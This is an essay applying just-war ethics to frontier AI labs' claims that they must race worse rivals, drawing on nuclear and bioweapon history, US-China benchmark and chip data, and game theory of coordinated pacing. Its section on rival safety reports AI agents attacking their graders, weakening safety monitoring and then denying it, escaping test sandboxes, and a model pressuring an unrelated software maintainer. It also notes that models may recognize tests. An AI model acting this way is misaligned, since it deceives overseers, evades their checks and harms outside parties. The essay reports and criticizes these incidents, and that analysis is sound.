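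This objection is partly right, since preparing for war takes less justification than starting one, but it still takes some. Van der Linden (2010), in *Just Military Preparedness (Jus ante Bellum)*, argues that just war theory needs a separate set of principles for preparing to fight. As Mitt Regan and Jovana Davidovic explain his view, a state must prepare in ways that minimize the risk of resorting to force unjustly or using it unjustly. His *Barack Obama, Resort to Force, and U.S. Military Hegemony* (2009) argues that the United States would violate every principle of just preparedness by trying to remain militarily dominant. This is a problem for the view that democracies must keep a commanding lead in AI, because a lead large enough to restrain a worse actor is also large enough to abuse.

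Regan and Davidovic apply these ideas to weapons that use AI to choose targets. They think a state may develop such weapons to protect its people, but only if it tests them rigorously before deploying them and avoids alarming other states into rushing out untested weapons of their own. A frontier lab can meet the testing requirement by itself, but it has much less control over whether its progress makes rivals hurry, a danger that Anthropic acknowledges.

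The philosopher John Forge is far stricter. According to Leveringhaus's review of his book *The Morality of Weapons Research*, Forge holds that designing weapons is neither permissible nor excusable. He accepts that some wars of defense are just, but argues that a weapon design is knowledge, and its inventors can't know who will use it later or what for. His conclusion seems too strong, since it appears to condemn engineers who designed weapons to stop Hitler. Still, he is right that a design outlasts the emergency that prompted it. If a lab builds a capability to stay ahead of a rival, other people may still be copying it after that rival has gone out of business.

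Nuclear deterrence is a more promising precedent for the labs. Gregory Kavka, in *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence*, imagines a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate. Retaliating would be wrong, because it would kill millions of innocent people and might destroy the human race. We normally assume that it is wrong to intend a wrong act. Kavka thinks this nation is an exception, because its intention will very likely prevent the attack, and then it won't have to retaliate. McMahan, in *Deterrence and Deontology*, agrees that the intention to retaliate doesn't by itself make deterrence immoral, but he thinks there are other strong arguments against deterrence.

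Kavka's exception applies only when the stakes are enormous, the threat is very likely to work, and there is little risk of having to carry it out. It might cover a government that kept a dangerous model locked away to deter an attack. It wouldn't help against a careless lab, because threats can't stop a lab from having an accident it never expected. It also fits commercial labs badly, since they sell access to their models. Unlike a stored warhead, which is fairly safe until someone launches it, a model that its makers can't control could be dangerous from the first day they run it.

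### The people who have done nothing

If a rival were planning a conquest and the evidence were overwhelming, that would help to justify harming the planners. On McMahan's account, people become liable to defensive harm when they are morally responsible for an unjust threat, and someone who plans a murder is responsible for one before he attacks. McMahan even thinks a firm intention to kill can be enough, though other people can rarely be sure that someone has one.

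Acting against someone on a prediction alone wrongs him, however accurate the prediction is. McMahan imagines a five-year-old boy whose rare combination of genes gives him a more than 99 percent chance of becoming a serial killer, even after the best treatment. The boy torments animals and bullies his playmates, but he has committed no crime. McMahan allows that we might be permitted to confine him for life if nothing milder would protect people. But we would still wrong him, and we would owe him the most normal and happy life we could provide.

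A threat can therefore be almost certain before anyone is liable for it. McMahan raises the same problem about soldiers who know nothing of the attack their leaders are planning, and this is one reason he thinks preventive war can rarely be justified. The schoolteacher in Lagos has an even stronger claim than those soldiers, who have at least joined an army. More evidence against the rival gives the lab a stronger reason to act, but it can't show that she has done anything to lose her rights.

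The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* distinguishes liability justifications from lesser-evil justifications, and the number of people harmed matters differently in each. If fifty villains are trying to murder you, you may kill all fifty if you have to, because each is liable and their deaths don't add up to outweigh your life. But you may not save yourself in a way that would kill even one passerby. McMahan writes in *The Limits of Self-Defense* that harm to a bystander must be "substantially less" than the harm it prevents. Harms to bystanders do add up, so a lab that endangers billions of them has to count them all.

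In *Defensive Killing*, Helen Frowe holds that bystanders, people who pose no threat, can never be liable, so only a lesser-evil justification could permit harming them. *Material contribution, responsibility, and liability* objects that some bystanders are morally responsible for threats they don't pose themselves. A man who hires a killer and stays at home would be an example, and an investor who knowingly finances a reckless lab might be another. The teacher is not liable on either view, and neither are most of the people a frontier lab puts at risk.

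Frowe also rejects the usual view that a lesser-evil justification only permits you to act. She thinks you are almost always required to, so you must turn the runaway trolley away from five people and toward one. If she is right, a lab that is justified in building a dangerous capability before a worse actor does would have a duty to build it, even after building stopped being profitable, which few companies would want to accept.

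The labs' reply that they are protecting the people they endanger is more convincing for some threats than for others. If a careless rival is about to lose control of a superintelligence, a lab that prevents it protects the teacher along with everyone else. If a government is planning to invade its neighbor, the neighbor's citizens have the most to gain from a defensive model, while the teacher shares the risk of an accident and may gain very little. A government with a known plan is the most definite of the three threats, but a lab that cites it has a weaker answer for most of the people the lab endangers.

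To meet the just cause condition, a lab must be able to say who the worse actor is, such as a particular government or a careless rival. Judging whether any lab meets it also requires evidence of how that actor behaves, what it intends and how close it is to building the capability.

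## Checking the claims about rivals

A lab that says a worse actor is close behind is claiming as fact that the rival will soon have the capability and would do more harm with it than the lab would. Governments and scientists have often made the same claims about weapons, and historians have since learned what many of the feared rivals were actually doing.

### The German atomic bomb

Chemists in Berlin discovered in December 1938 that uranium atoms could split. The following August, Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that this might lead to extremely powerful bombs. He added that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had taken over. Germany had some of the world's best physicists and a leader who plainly meant to conquer his neighbors, so it was reasonable to fear a German bomb.

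By 1942 the American belief that Germany was racing to build a bomb was out of date. In the first half of that year, German officials decided that a bomb was unlikely to be ready in time to affect the war, and they kept the research small. The Americans didn't know this. That summer the US Army took over the American work and turned it into the Manhattan Project, which employed well over 100,000 people at its height.

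In November 1944, the Alsos mission, a team of American soldiers and scientists who followed the Allied armies to investigate German research, reached Strasbourg and seized the papers of the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's chief scientist, concluded from them that Germany was nowhere near building an atomic bomb.

The Polish-born physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project at Los Alamos early in 1944. He hated the idea of the bomb, but he thought only the threat of retaliation could stop Hitler from using one. When he heard late that year that the Germans had abandoned their bomb program, he asked to leave, and was gone by Christmas. He is the only scientist known to have left the project for that reason before the bomb was finished.

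In a 1985 essay, "Leaving the Bomb Project", Rotblat recalled why his colleagues stayed. Most often, they said they were curious to see whether their calculations were right before anyone debated using the bomb. Others hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared that leaving would hurt their careers. In his view, most were content to let other people decide what to do with their work. According to Rotblat, General Leslie Groves, the project's military head, had already said at a dinner in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets.

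Some of these reasons were respectable. But fear of Germany had persuaded many people to start working on the project, and almost nobody stopped when that fear turned out to be groundless. By then the project had momentum and new justifications. A lab employee who joins because of a particular rival could guard against this by writing down beforehand what news about that rival would make her leave.

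### The bomber gap and the missile gap

In July 1955, at an air show near Moscow, a group of new Soviet bombers flew past, circled out of sight and flew past again. Foreign observers counted them twice. American analysts soon predicted that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of long-range bombers by the end of the decade, far more than the United States. U-2 spy planes began crossing Soviet territory in July 1956 and photographed far fewer.

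The fear then moved to missiles. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in October 1957, American intelligence predicted that the Soviets could have 500 intercontinental missiles within a few years. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president on this "missile gap" in 1960. In September 1961, analysts used photographs from the first spy satellites to cut their estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. The true number was probably about four, and the United States was well ahead.

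The US Air Force, which stood to get the new bombers and missiles, tended to give the highest estimates, while the Army and Navy gave lower ones. Air Force officers may well have believed their figures, because people with little evidence tend to assume whatever suits their plans. The correction also had limited effect. The United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles, the Soviet Union built up its own force, and by about 1970 the Soviets actually had more land-based missiles than the Americans.

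### Germ weapons, and a fear that was right

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons program in 1969, and in 1972 the two superpowers signed a treaty banning such weapons. The Soviet Union then secretly expanded its own program. Ken Alibek, who became its deputy chief, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues were told the Americans had kept a secret program too. He believed this until December 1991, when he toured American sites as an inspector and found no weapons program. By then the Soviet program had killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, where anthrax escaped from a military plant in 1979.

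The secrecy that hid the Soviet program from its victims also led Western governments to badly underestimate it until one of its senior scientists defected to Britain in 1989. The Americans therefore worried too little about a program that was still running, while the Soviets feared an American program that had already ended.

Fear of a Soviet atomic bomb, on the other hand, was well founded. Stalin ordered an all-out effort in August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb on August 29, 1949. The month before, the CIA had judged mid-1953 the most likely date. Some Soviet scientists had also been right about the Americans. In 1942 the physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing work on splitting the atom. He guessed that the research had become secret and told Stalin so in a letter.

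American work on the atomic bomb helped the Soviet Union build its own sooner. The Soviets had spies at Los Alamos, and their first bomb closely copied an American design.

These cases are famous and were chosen partly for their dramatic endings, so they can't establish how often such fears are right. Seized papers, aerial photographs, inspections and defectors settled the question in each case where the fear was wrong, and radioactive dust collected by an American plane settled it in 1949. The people running the programs were a much poorer guide to their rivals, which suggests that this kind of evidence is worth having.

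### How far behind the rivals are

The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one index of AI ability. On that index, every leading model since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months.

Other estimates are similar. In May, Anthropic said America led by "at least several months", and analysts at Brookings, an American think tank, say several months or more. In late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could reach nine months because of export controls, China's less mature chips and a crackdown on distillation.

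The gap may be wider or narrower for particular skills. In July the British and American governments' AI testing institutes assessed how well Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could carry out cyberattacks. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a complete working attack. Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent overall, against an average of 76.2 percent for the top American models. But in December EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reported that its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, took only 93 days to match a proprietary American model on a different measure. On another index, it remained 11 to 12 points behind the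 best closed models.

Anyone can download and alter open-weight models, so for malicious users the relevant gap is between those models and closed ones. Since January 2026, open-weight models have trailed closed models by an average of four months on Epoch AI's general index. The gap in cyberattack skills was six to seven months in October, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. If that gap holds, by next summer anyone with enough computing power will be able to run a model about as good at hacking as today's best closed models.

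All these figures compare models that outsiders can test. A lab in either country may have a better model that it hasn't released, which wouldn't be included in these comparisons.

### China's shortage of chips

Computing power is easier to observe than ability because data centers take up land. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied a site in Inner Mongolia that is probably one of China's largest AI data centers. They counted the cooling units in satellite photographs to estimate how much heat the buildings could shed, and from that, how much power the computers could use. Colored smears over the rooftop fans in some images showed that the fans were turning, so the buildings were probably in use.

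They then used Huawei's sales to estimate which chips would fill the buildings. They put the total computing power at the equivalent of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a common unit for such comparisons, with a 90 percent chance that the true figure is between 36,000 and 141,000. The central estimate is about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data center.

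This site is only part of China's computing power, since China has other large data centers and Chinese labs also use smuggled American chips. But the national figures are just as lopsided. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia. Epoch AI doesn't expect the Horinger site to catch up soon either. In *Huawei Horinger*, its dated record of the construction, it forecasts that the site will have the equivalent of 141,000 H100s in early 2028, still far less than Colossus 2 has now.

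It is odd that labs so short of chips are only about seven months behind. Part of the explanation may be that following the leading labs is easier than working without a lead to follow. If so, the gap doesn't show how fast these labs would advance on their own.

*"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) argues that the useful question is how large the gap would be if American labs slowed down. It separates the Chinese ability that comes from China's own chips, talent and data from the ability that comes from the United States through smuggled chips, espionage, help from American models, and distillation. On a panel with Anthropic and OpenAI, recorded in Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, a speaker put the American lead at six to nine months but thought it could be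 closer to 18 without distillation. The speaker added that distillation never takes a lab all the way to the frontier.

So a seven-month gap is good evidence that a Chinese lab can soon match what American labs have already built, but much weaker evidence that it would build the next advance seven months later if the Americans stopped. This supports a joint slowdown more than it supports one company stopping alone, because Chinese labs could keep copying the American companies that continued.

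### Whether China is racing

A rival can be months behind without trying to build the capability first. Germany had capable physicists and a uranium project in 1943, but it wasn't racing to build a bomb.

The strongest evidence that China isn't racing toward AGI comes from its government's published plans and spending. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that the AI+ Initiative, China's most detailed national plan for AI, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. The plan aims to spread AI through factories, services and other industries to help an economy with an aging population. The five-year plan released in March 2026 does say China will "explore development paths" for general AI, but that is mild language for a crash program. The government has also made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a serious state project would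 need to do.

Spending fits this picture. Brookings reports that Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025 alone. But this evidence is ambiguous, because Chinese companies might spend more if they could buy the chips. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, so some Chinese companies are trying even if their government isn't pushing them.

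Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, also conclude that China doesn't obviously talk or act in public as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They add that it might start trying if it came to believe the Americans were racing. Their support isn't fully independent, because they rely partly on Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who also co-wrote the paper behind the Transformer article. We could also learn little about a secret program from public plans, since a country can sign a treaty against biological weapons while making them, as the Soviet Union did.

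Still, anyone who says that China is racing should be able to cite evidence. According to Transformer, Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said that OpenAI would need billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch".

Anthropic's argument in *2028* depends less on a race to AGI. The company points to what the Chinese government already does, for example its use of facial recognition and mass surveillance in Xinjiang. It also reports that the Chinese army has bought DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. A government can do all this with models that are some months old. A policy of spreading AI through the economy and the state would suit surveillance better than a sprint toward superintelligence would. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s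 Dogma on US-China AI Competition* accuses the company of treating its beliefs about China as dogma and ignoring contrary evidence. That may be fair about the race, but the surveillance in Xinjiang is well documented.

The evidence therefore supports the fear of repression much better than the fear that China will reach superintelligence first. But an American lead does less to prevent repression than to prevent the other feared harms, which weakens the case for racing.

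### Whether the rivals are less safe

Anthropic reports that only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety test results as of last year, and that none had published tests of whether their models would help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In April an assessment found that Kimi K2.5, an earlier Moonshot model, refused requests about such weapons far less often than the leading American models did. Anthropic has an interest in this comparison, but outsiders ran the assessment, and anyone can check what the labs have published.

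The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has called for pauses in AI development, asks a panel of independent experts to grade AI companies. In the December 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index, Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+ and Google DeepMind got a C. The Chinese companies Z.ai and DeepSeek got a D, as did the American companies Meta and xAI. Alibaba, which is also Chinese, got a D-. No company scored above a D for its plans to keep control of very powerful AI.

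Those grades give the leading labs' argument some support, since these labs did better than most of their rivals. But the grades don't divide along national lines, and even if the leading labs are ahead, there may be no lab that is ready to build dangerous capabilities.

The labs that call themselves careful have also had serious failures this year. Amodei describes an attack in which OpenAI's agents sacrificed themselves for the success of the group and tried to break into the system grading them. The attack did little damage, but it helped change his mind about pacing. He fears that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the whole internet. He also says that milder incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

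Fortune reported that by mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving. Later that month the company described two more cases, in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied it. According to ABC News, OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation.

Anthropic's worst published case came in July, when the UK AI Security Institute was testing the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project unrelated to the test and set up fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute reported in October that no harm resulted, while Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". When the institute replayed the scenario with newer Claude models, they attacked less often,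 but their output also more often described the scenario as a test. It is hard to know whether the newer models behaved better or were only better at recognizing a test.

Counting such cases is a poor way to rank labs. OpenAI and Anthropic look bad partly because they publish their failures, and a lab that published nothing would have no failures on record. Their models are also among the most capable, and a weaker model might have tried the same things and failed. But the incidents do undermine the step from "we care more about safety" to "the capability is safe with us", because a lab may be more careful than its rivals and still be unable to control what it builds.

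### Why each lab thinks it is the careful one

In 1981 the psychologist Ola Svenson reported that 88 percent of a group of American drivers thought they were safer than the group's median driver. AI labs also tend to think they are safer than their rivals. OpenAI's founders didn't trust Google, and some of OpenAI's researchers were so alarmed by OpenAI's own pace that they left to found Anthropic.

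People who claim that their lab is more careful than its rivals may be sincere. They hear their colleagues' worries before a release, but they see only their rivals' finished products. They also judge by standards they chose themselves. A company that cares most about studying how models behave will notice that its rivals do less of it, and one that wants to spread power widely will notice which rivals keep their models to themselves. Staff who stop believing that their lab is the careful one also tend to leave, so those who remain increasingly agree with each other.

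AI companies also have financial and policy reasons to overstate the threat from rivals. Rendall and colleagues compare the AI industry to earlier groups that had privileged information, gained from competition and exaggerated foreign threats. Testifying to the Senate in 2018 after a scandal over Facebook users' data, Mark Zuckerberg warned that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. In 2024 a website paid for by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz claimed that a California bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI".

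Some parties have the opposite incentive. Nvidia, which wants to sell more chips to China, calls export controls misguided. Chinese officials have reasons to say the controls don't work, while Chinese executives who want American chips have reasons to say they do. Outsiders can't settle the matter by finding someone with no stake in it, so they have to look for claims they can check without trusting whoever makes them.

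To judge how close a rival is, she can look at test results from government institutes, satellite photographs, chip sales and public budgets. Forecasts with dates are especially useful. For example, Epoch AI expects another building at the Inner Mongolia site to be running by about December 22, and new images could prove that wrong. To judge a lab's safety, she can ask whether it published its tests before releasing a model, how soon it reported its failures, and whether it kept its promises when they became hard to keep.

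She would learn more from inspection. Amodei has committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access so they can check its safety practices and report incidents, much as bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks. If Anthropic keeps this promise, outsiders will have better grounds than its own word for calling it careful. If a rival refuses to give the same access, that would be some evidence against it, though it could have other reasons for refusing.

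The evidence available in December 2026 doesn't settle whether the just cause condition is met. Rivals are close enough to worry about, and some are measurably less careful. But there is little public evidence that China is racing to superintelligence, and no lab has proved that its nearest competitors would do worse with a dangerous capability than it would.

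## Necessity: whether a less dangerous course was open

A lab that could prove a careless rival was three months behind would still have to show that no less dangerous response would protect people nearly as well as building the dangerous capability first. Writers on war usually call this condition last resort. Hurka gives diplomacy as an example of a less destructive means that a government must not ignore. The philosopher Suzanne Uniacke argues that last resort has the same structure as necessity in self-defense.

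### What necessity requires

Lazar's *Necessity in Self-Defense and War* explains why the necessity condition must weigh the harm an option does against its chance of stopping the threat. Suppose a woman is trying to kill a man, who can either shoot her dead, with a 90 percent chance of saving himself, or disarm her and break her rib, with a 50 percent chance. The simple version of the condition, that you may not do more harm than it takes to stop the threat, would require him to disarm her, because that could work and does less harm. It would require the same if the chance were 10 percent, which gives far too little weight to his life. But if disarming her had an 85 percent chance of working, killing her to gain another five percentage points would give far too little weight to hers.

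Lazar therefore compares the options two at a time, by both the harm each one risks and the harm it averts. The more harmful option is necessary only if the extra protection justifies the extra harm. Harm to a bystander counts for more than the same harm to an attacker. Lazar also judges by the evidence a reasonable person would have had at the time. If the man could have raised a barrier by pressing a hidden button he had no way of knowing about, shooting was still necessary.

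The table applies this to a lab. The figures are invented, and stand for percentage points on the chance of a catastrophe.

| Course | Risk added | Risk removed |
|---|---|---|
| Stand aside | 0 | 0 |
| Study existing models and press for rules | 1 | 4 |
| Build at the frontier | 5 | 7 |

Building at the frontier isn't necessary, because compared with the middle course it adds four points of risk and removes only three. It looks better than standing aside, since in that comparison it removes two points more than it adds. A lab that says "if we don't, someone worse will" is comparing building with standing aside alone, so it would miss that the middle course is less dangerous.

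High stakes can also strengthen the lab's case. Lazar notes that any improvement in a defender's chance of success is worth more when he is protecting ten people than when he is protecting only himself. If building at the frontier made human extinction one percentage point less likely than the next best course would, that difference would be worth a great deal.

Only options available to a lab count. It cannot sign a treaty with China or ban chip exports, but it can campaign for both while it does other things. The fair comparison is therefore between building at the frontier and the best combination of everything else the lab could do.

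### What a lab can do by itself

A lab could do its safety research on models that already exist. Anthropic's original reason for building large models was that some dangers might appear only in them, and in 2023 that was a fair point. Amodei writes that a pause made little sense then because models were too weak to act coherently in the world or to deceive anyone much, so studying them would have revealed little about such dangers. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He thinks an extra year or two of research before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

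This weakens the argument that safety research requires the next model, though results from one model may not hold for a stronger one, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge. But a lab that calls its current models a gold mine can't consistently claim that it must quickly replace them to learn anything.

Amodei's view of 2023 also leaves out work that could have begun then, however capable the models were. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that laws and institutions adapt slowly, and that better machine learning can't speed this up much. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that the world still lacks the technical and governance tools to slow AI development deliberately. People could have spent the previous three years building those tools.

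A lab could also stay somewhat behind the frontier. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes how Anthropic influences its rivals. When a candidate chooses Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates have done so. He believes this works best for the leading company, but admits that it still works to some extent for other companies and that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

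That concession is important because it means a lab could have some of the benefit of setting an example with less of the harm. Amodei even denies that a race to the top means hurrying to finish safe AI before anyone else finishes the unsafe kind. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence anyway, which induces others to race too. He also thinks that the industry's best safety practices are still woefully inadequate, so getting rivals to copy them does little to make up for the racing.

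The cost of staying behind is mostly commercial. Anthropic told investors that its success depends largely on having the best models, and a lab that loses its customers also loses the money that pays for its research. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, told the podcast host Rob Wiblin in July 2025 that only a competitive frontier company can reduce risk in certain ways: developing safety measures cheap enough for rivals to adopt, attracting talent by being responsible, and telling the world what the newest models can do. Anthropic probably needs to be competitive to do these things, but it is less clear that it needs to be first.

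A lab can improve its security and still build the dangerous model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe five security levels, the highest of which would stop a determined attack by a powerful state. Observers generally put AI companies at level two or three, and reaching four or five would take much longer than a few months. If a lab trains a dangerous model before it can protect it, the government it fears may steal it, as Stalin's spies stole some of the American work on the atomic bomb. Strong security wouldn't stop a rival from doing its own research. But if a lab could build the same model later and protect it from theft, it needs a separate justification for building it now with weak security.

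Karnofsky draws evidence about advocacy from campaigns Open Philanthropy funded to get grocers and fast food chains to stop buying eggs from caged hens. Companies often agreed after a handful of protesters turned up, and he estimates that about half of them, maybe more, have kept their promises. He thinks the campaigns worked because the change was cheap for the companies and still helped the hens. Outsiders could press AI companies for cheap safety measures in the same way, without training any models. But slowing down is expensive, and Karnofsky sees no way to reach a really low level of risk without government policy.

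Finally, a lab could promise to slow down if its rivals do. It loses little if they refuse, since it can carry on as before. OpenAI once made roughly this kind of promise when it said it would stop competing with a careful project that was ahead of it. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI can't be built safely, but this gives rivals no reason to slow down, because it depends on Anthropic changing its own mind. A lab could make a more useful promise by stating which companies have to slow down, by how much, and who would check.

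### When racing is the best choice

Whether such a promise could work depends on how rivals would respond. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from the prisoner's dilemma and revise its payoffs in three steps. Each row below gives one side's payoffs, and the other side's follow the same pattern because the game is symmetrical.

| Version | Neither races | Only you race | Only your rival races | Both race |
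|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The view of people who favor racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| 2. A race is more dangerous than they think | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 3. Winning may not bring dominance | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 4. Cooperation brings benefits of its own | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

In the first two versions, racing is what game theorists call a dominant choice, because it gives you more points whatever your rival does. Lowering the score for both sides racing from 2 points to 1 doesn't change that, since 1 point is still more than none.

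In the third version, racing and holding back leave you equally well off if your rival holds back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that racing is no longer dominant, which is true if "dominant" means better whatever your rival does. But racing still never leaves you worse off than holding back, and it leaves you better off if your rival races, so a cautious player would probably race anyway.

The fourth version is different. If your rival holds back, you get 5 points for holding back and 3 for racing. If your rival races, you do better by racing too. Each side therefore wants to cooperate, provided it trusts the other to do the same. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag together, but any hunter who doubts the others will go off alone after a hare.

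Your better choice depends on how likely your rival is to hold back. If that chance is *p*, whatever you do, holding back earns you 5*p* points on average, while racing earns you 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*. Holding back is therefore better when *p* is more than one third. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of their payoffs is meaningful, so the one-third figure is just an illustration.

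The answer changes if your choice affects your rival's. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that your rival will hold back. If that chance doesn't depend on what you do, racing is the better choice, because it earns 1.6 points on average and holding back earns 1.5. But if the chance falls to 10 percent when your rival sees you racing, then racing earns only 1.2 points and holding back is better.

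This can happen even in the first version, where racing is dominant. If your rival is 90 percent likely to hold back when you do, and 10 percent likely when you race, then holding back earns 2.7 points on average and racing earns 2.2. So showing that racing is dominant isn't enough to show that a lab should race. The lab also has to show that its rivals' choices don't depend on its own.

If a rival is certain to race, racing is the better choice under the payoffs in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's table. They don't take a position on this case, since they think no actor is certain to race. But they add in a footnote that human extinction may be much worse than an adversary's victory, and the table doesn't fully reflect this. If both sides racing were worth −1 instead of 1, holding back would be better even against a rival who was certain to race.

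### Do the rivals want to slow down?

Karnofsky thinks the prisoner's dilemma is the wrong model because it assumes that everyone would like to go slowly and races only out of fear of the others. He believes many people in AI want to race, either because they don't believe in the risks or because they would accept a 10 percent chance of destroying the world for a 10 percent chance of building the most successful business ever. If Anthropic dropped out, he says, these people would be delighted to have a better chance of winning. He expects progress would slow only slightly even if everyone who shares his worries stayed away from AI companies.

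In the table's terms, Karnofsky is saying that *p* is close to zero whatever Anthropic does. He rates humanity's handling of AI close to 0 out of 10, so he isn't complacent. But he has an obvious interest in the conclusion, because his wife is Anthropic's president and co-founder, and he has a large financial stake in the company.

Events since that interview have partly contradicted him. *Pacing the Frontier*, signed by employees including the chief scientist of OpenAI and a co-founder of Anthropic, says that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" its progress. This is the coordination problem that Karnofsky says doesn't exist.

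Amodei published his pacing plan that September. In the first step, each company gives outside evaluators lasting access to its work, which Anthropic has started to do on its own. In the second, companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits on how fast AI may improve without checks. In the third, democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed with the proposals the same day.

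But companies can agree in public without slowing down. *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) called it a rare moment of agreement but warned that other forces were still pushing the industry to speed up. Later that month, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that President Trump called "morally binding". It calls for outside evaluators and independent oversight by boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. Amodei signed it but called it only "a start". On the same day, OpenAI announced a set of more independent AI products, and the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

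Karnofsky is probably wrong that most leading companies would never want to slow down, but he may be right about how some of them will behave. The best way to find out would be to offer them a specific agreement and see which ones refused.

### What stands in the way of an agreement

One obstacle is antitrust law, which forbids competitors from agreeing to offer customers less. Six days after Amodei published his plan, people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company. They allege that the companies' leaders illegally agreed to slow down, which would leave subscribers with less for their money. Amodei had foreseen the problem and, in his essay, asked the government to mediate talks between the labs "or at least enable" them.

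Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that the possibility of an antitrust case can deter labs from cooperating, even if they would win. He lists joint measures including testing each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in a 2025 pilot, and telling each other about accidents. Labs could also agree to pause if a model crossed a danger threshold, which would probably attract the most legal suspicion. He wants Congress or the regulators to say clearly what is allowed. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce in November opposed a formal exemption for AI companies but welcomed guidance.

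Antitrust law is a much weaker excuse for a lab that won't slow down on its own. Huamani reports that the plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down for safety if it makes that decision alone. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they also don't object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. Labs can clearly pause when they want to. Fortune reported in late September that OpenAI was pausing training for the second time, after its agents had again escaped from a secure test environment.

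Another obstacle is deciding what to limit. When Altman and Brockman proposed limits on AI capabilities on November 30, they suggested a measure from Pachocki, perplexity, which scores how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Limiting it would also push labs toward more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from scores on its work.

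Limiting the computing power used in training might not work well either. Kaplan wrote that better algorithms have driven most of the recent gains, and that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less computing power to train than outsiders had assumed. These are hard problems, but two companies arguing over how to measure a limit have at least accepted that there should be one.

Amodei says coordinated pacing would let labs take time for safety work without losing their commercial advantage or the United States' lead. If he is right, a less dangerous course exists and would protect people at least as well. It remains uncertain whether a lab can get others to take it.

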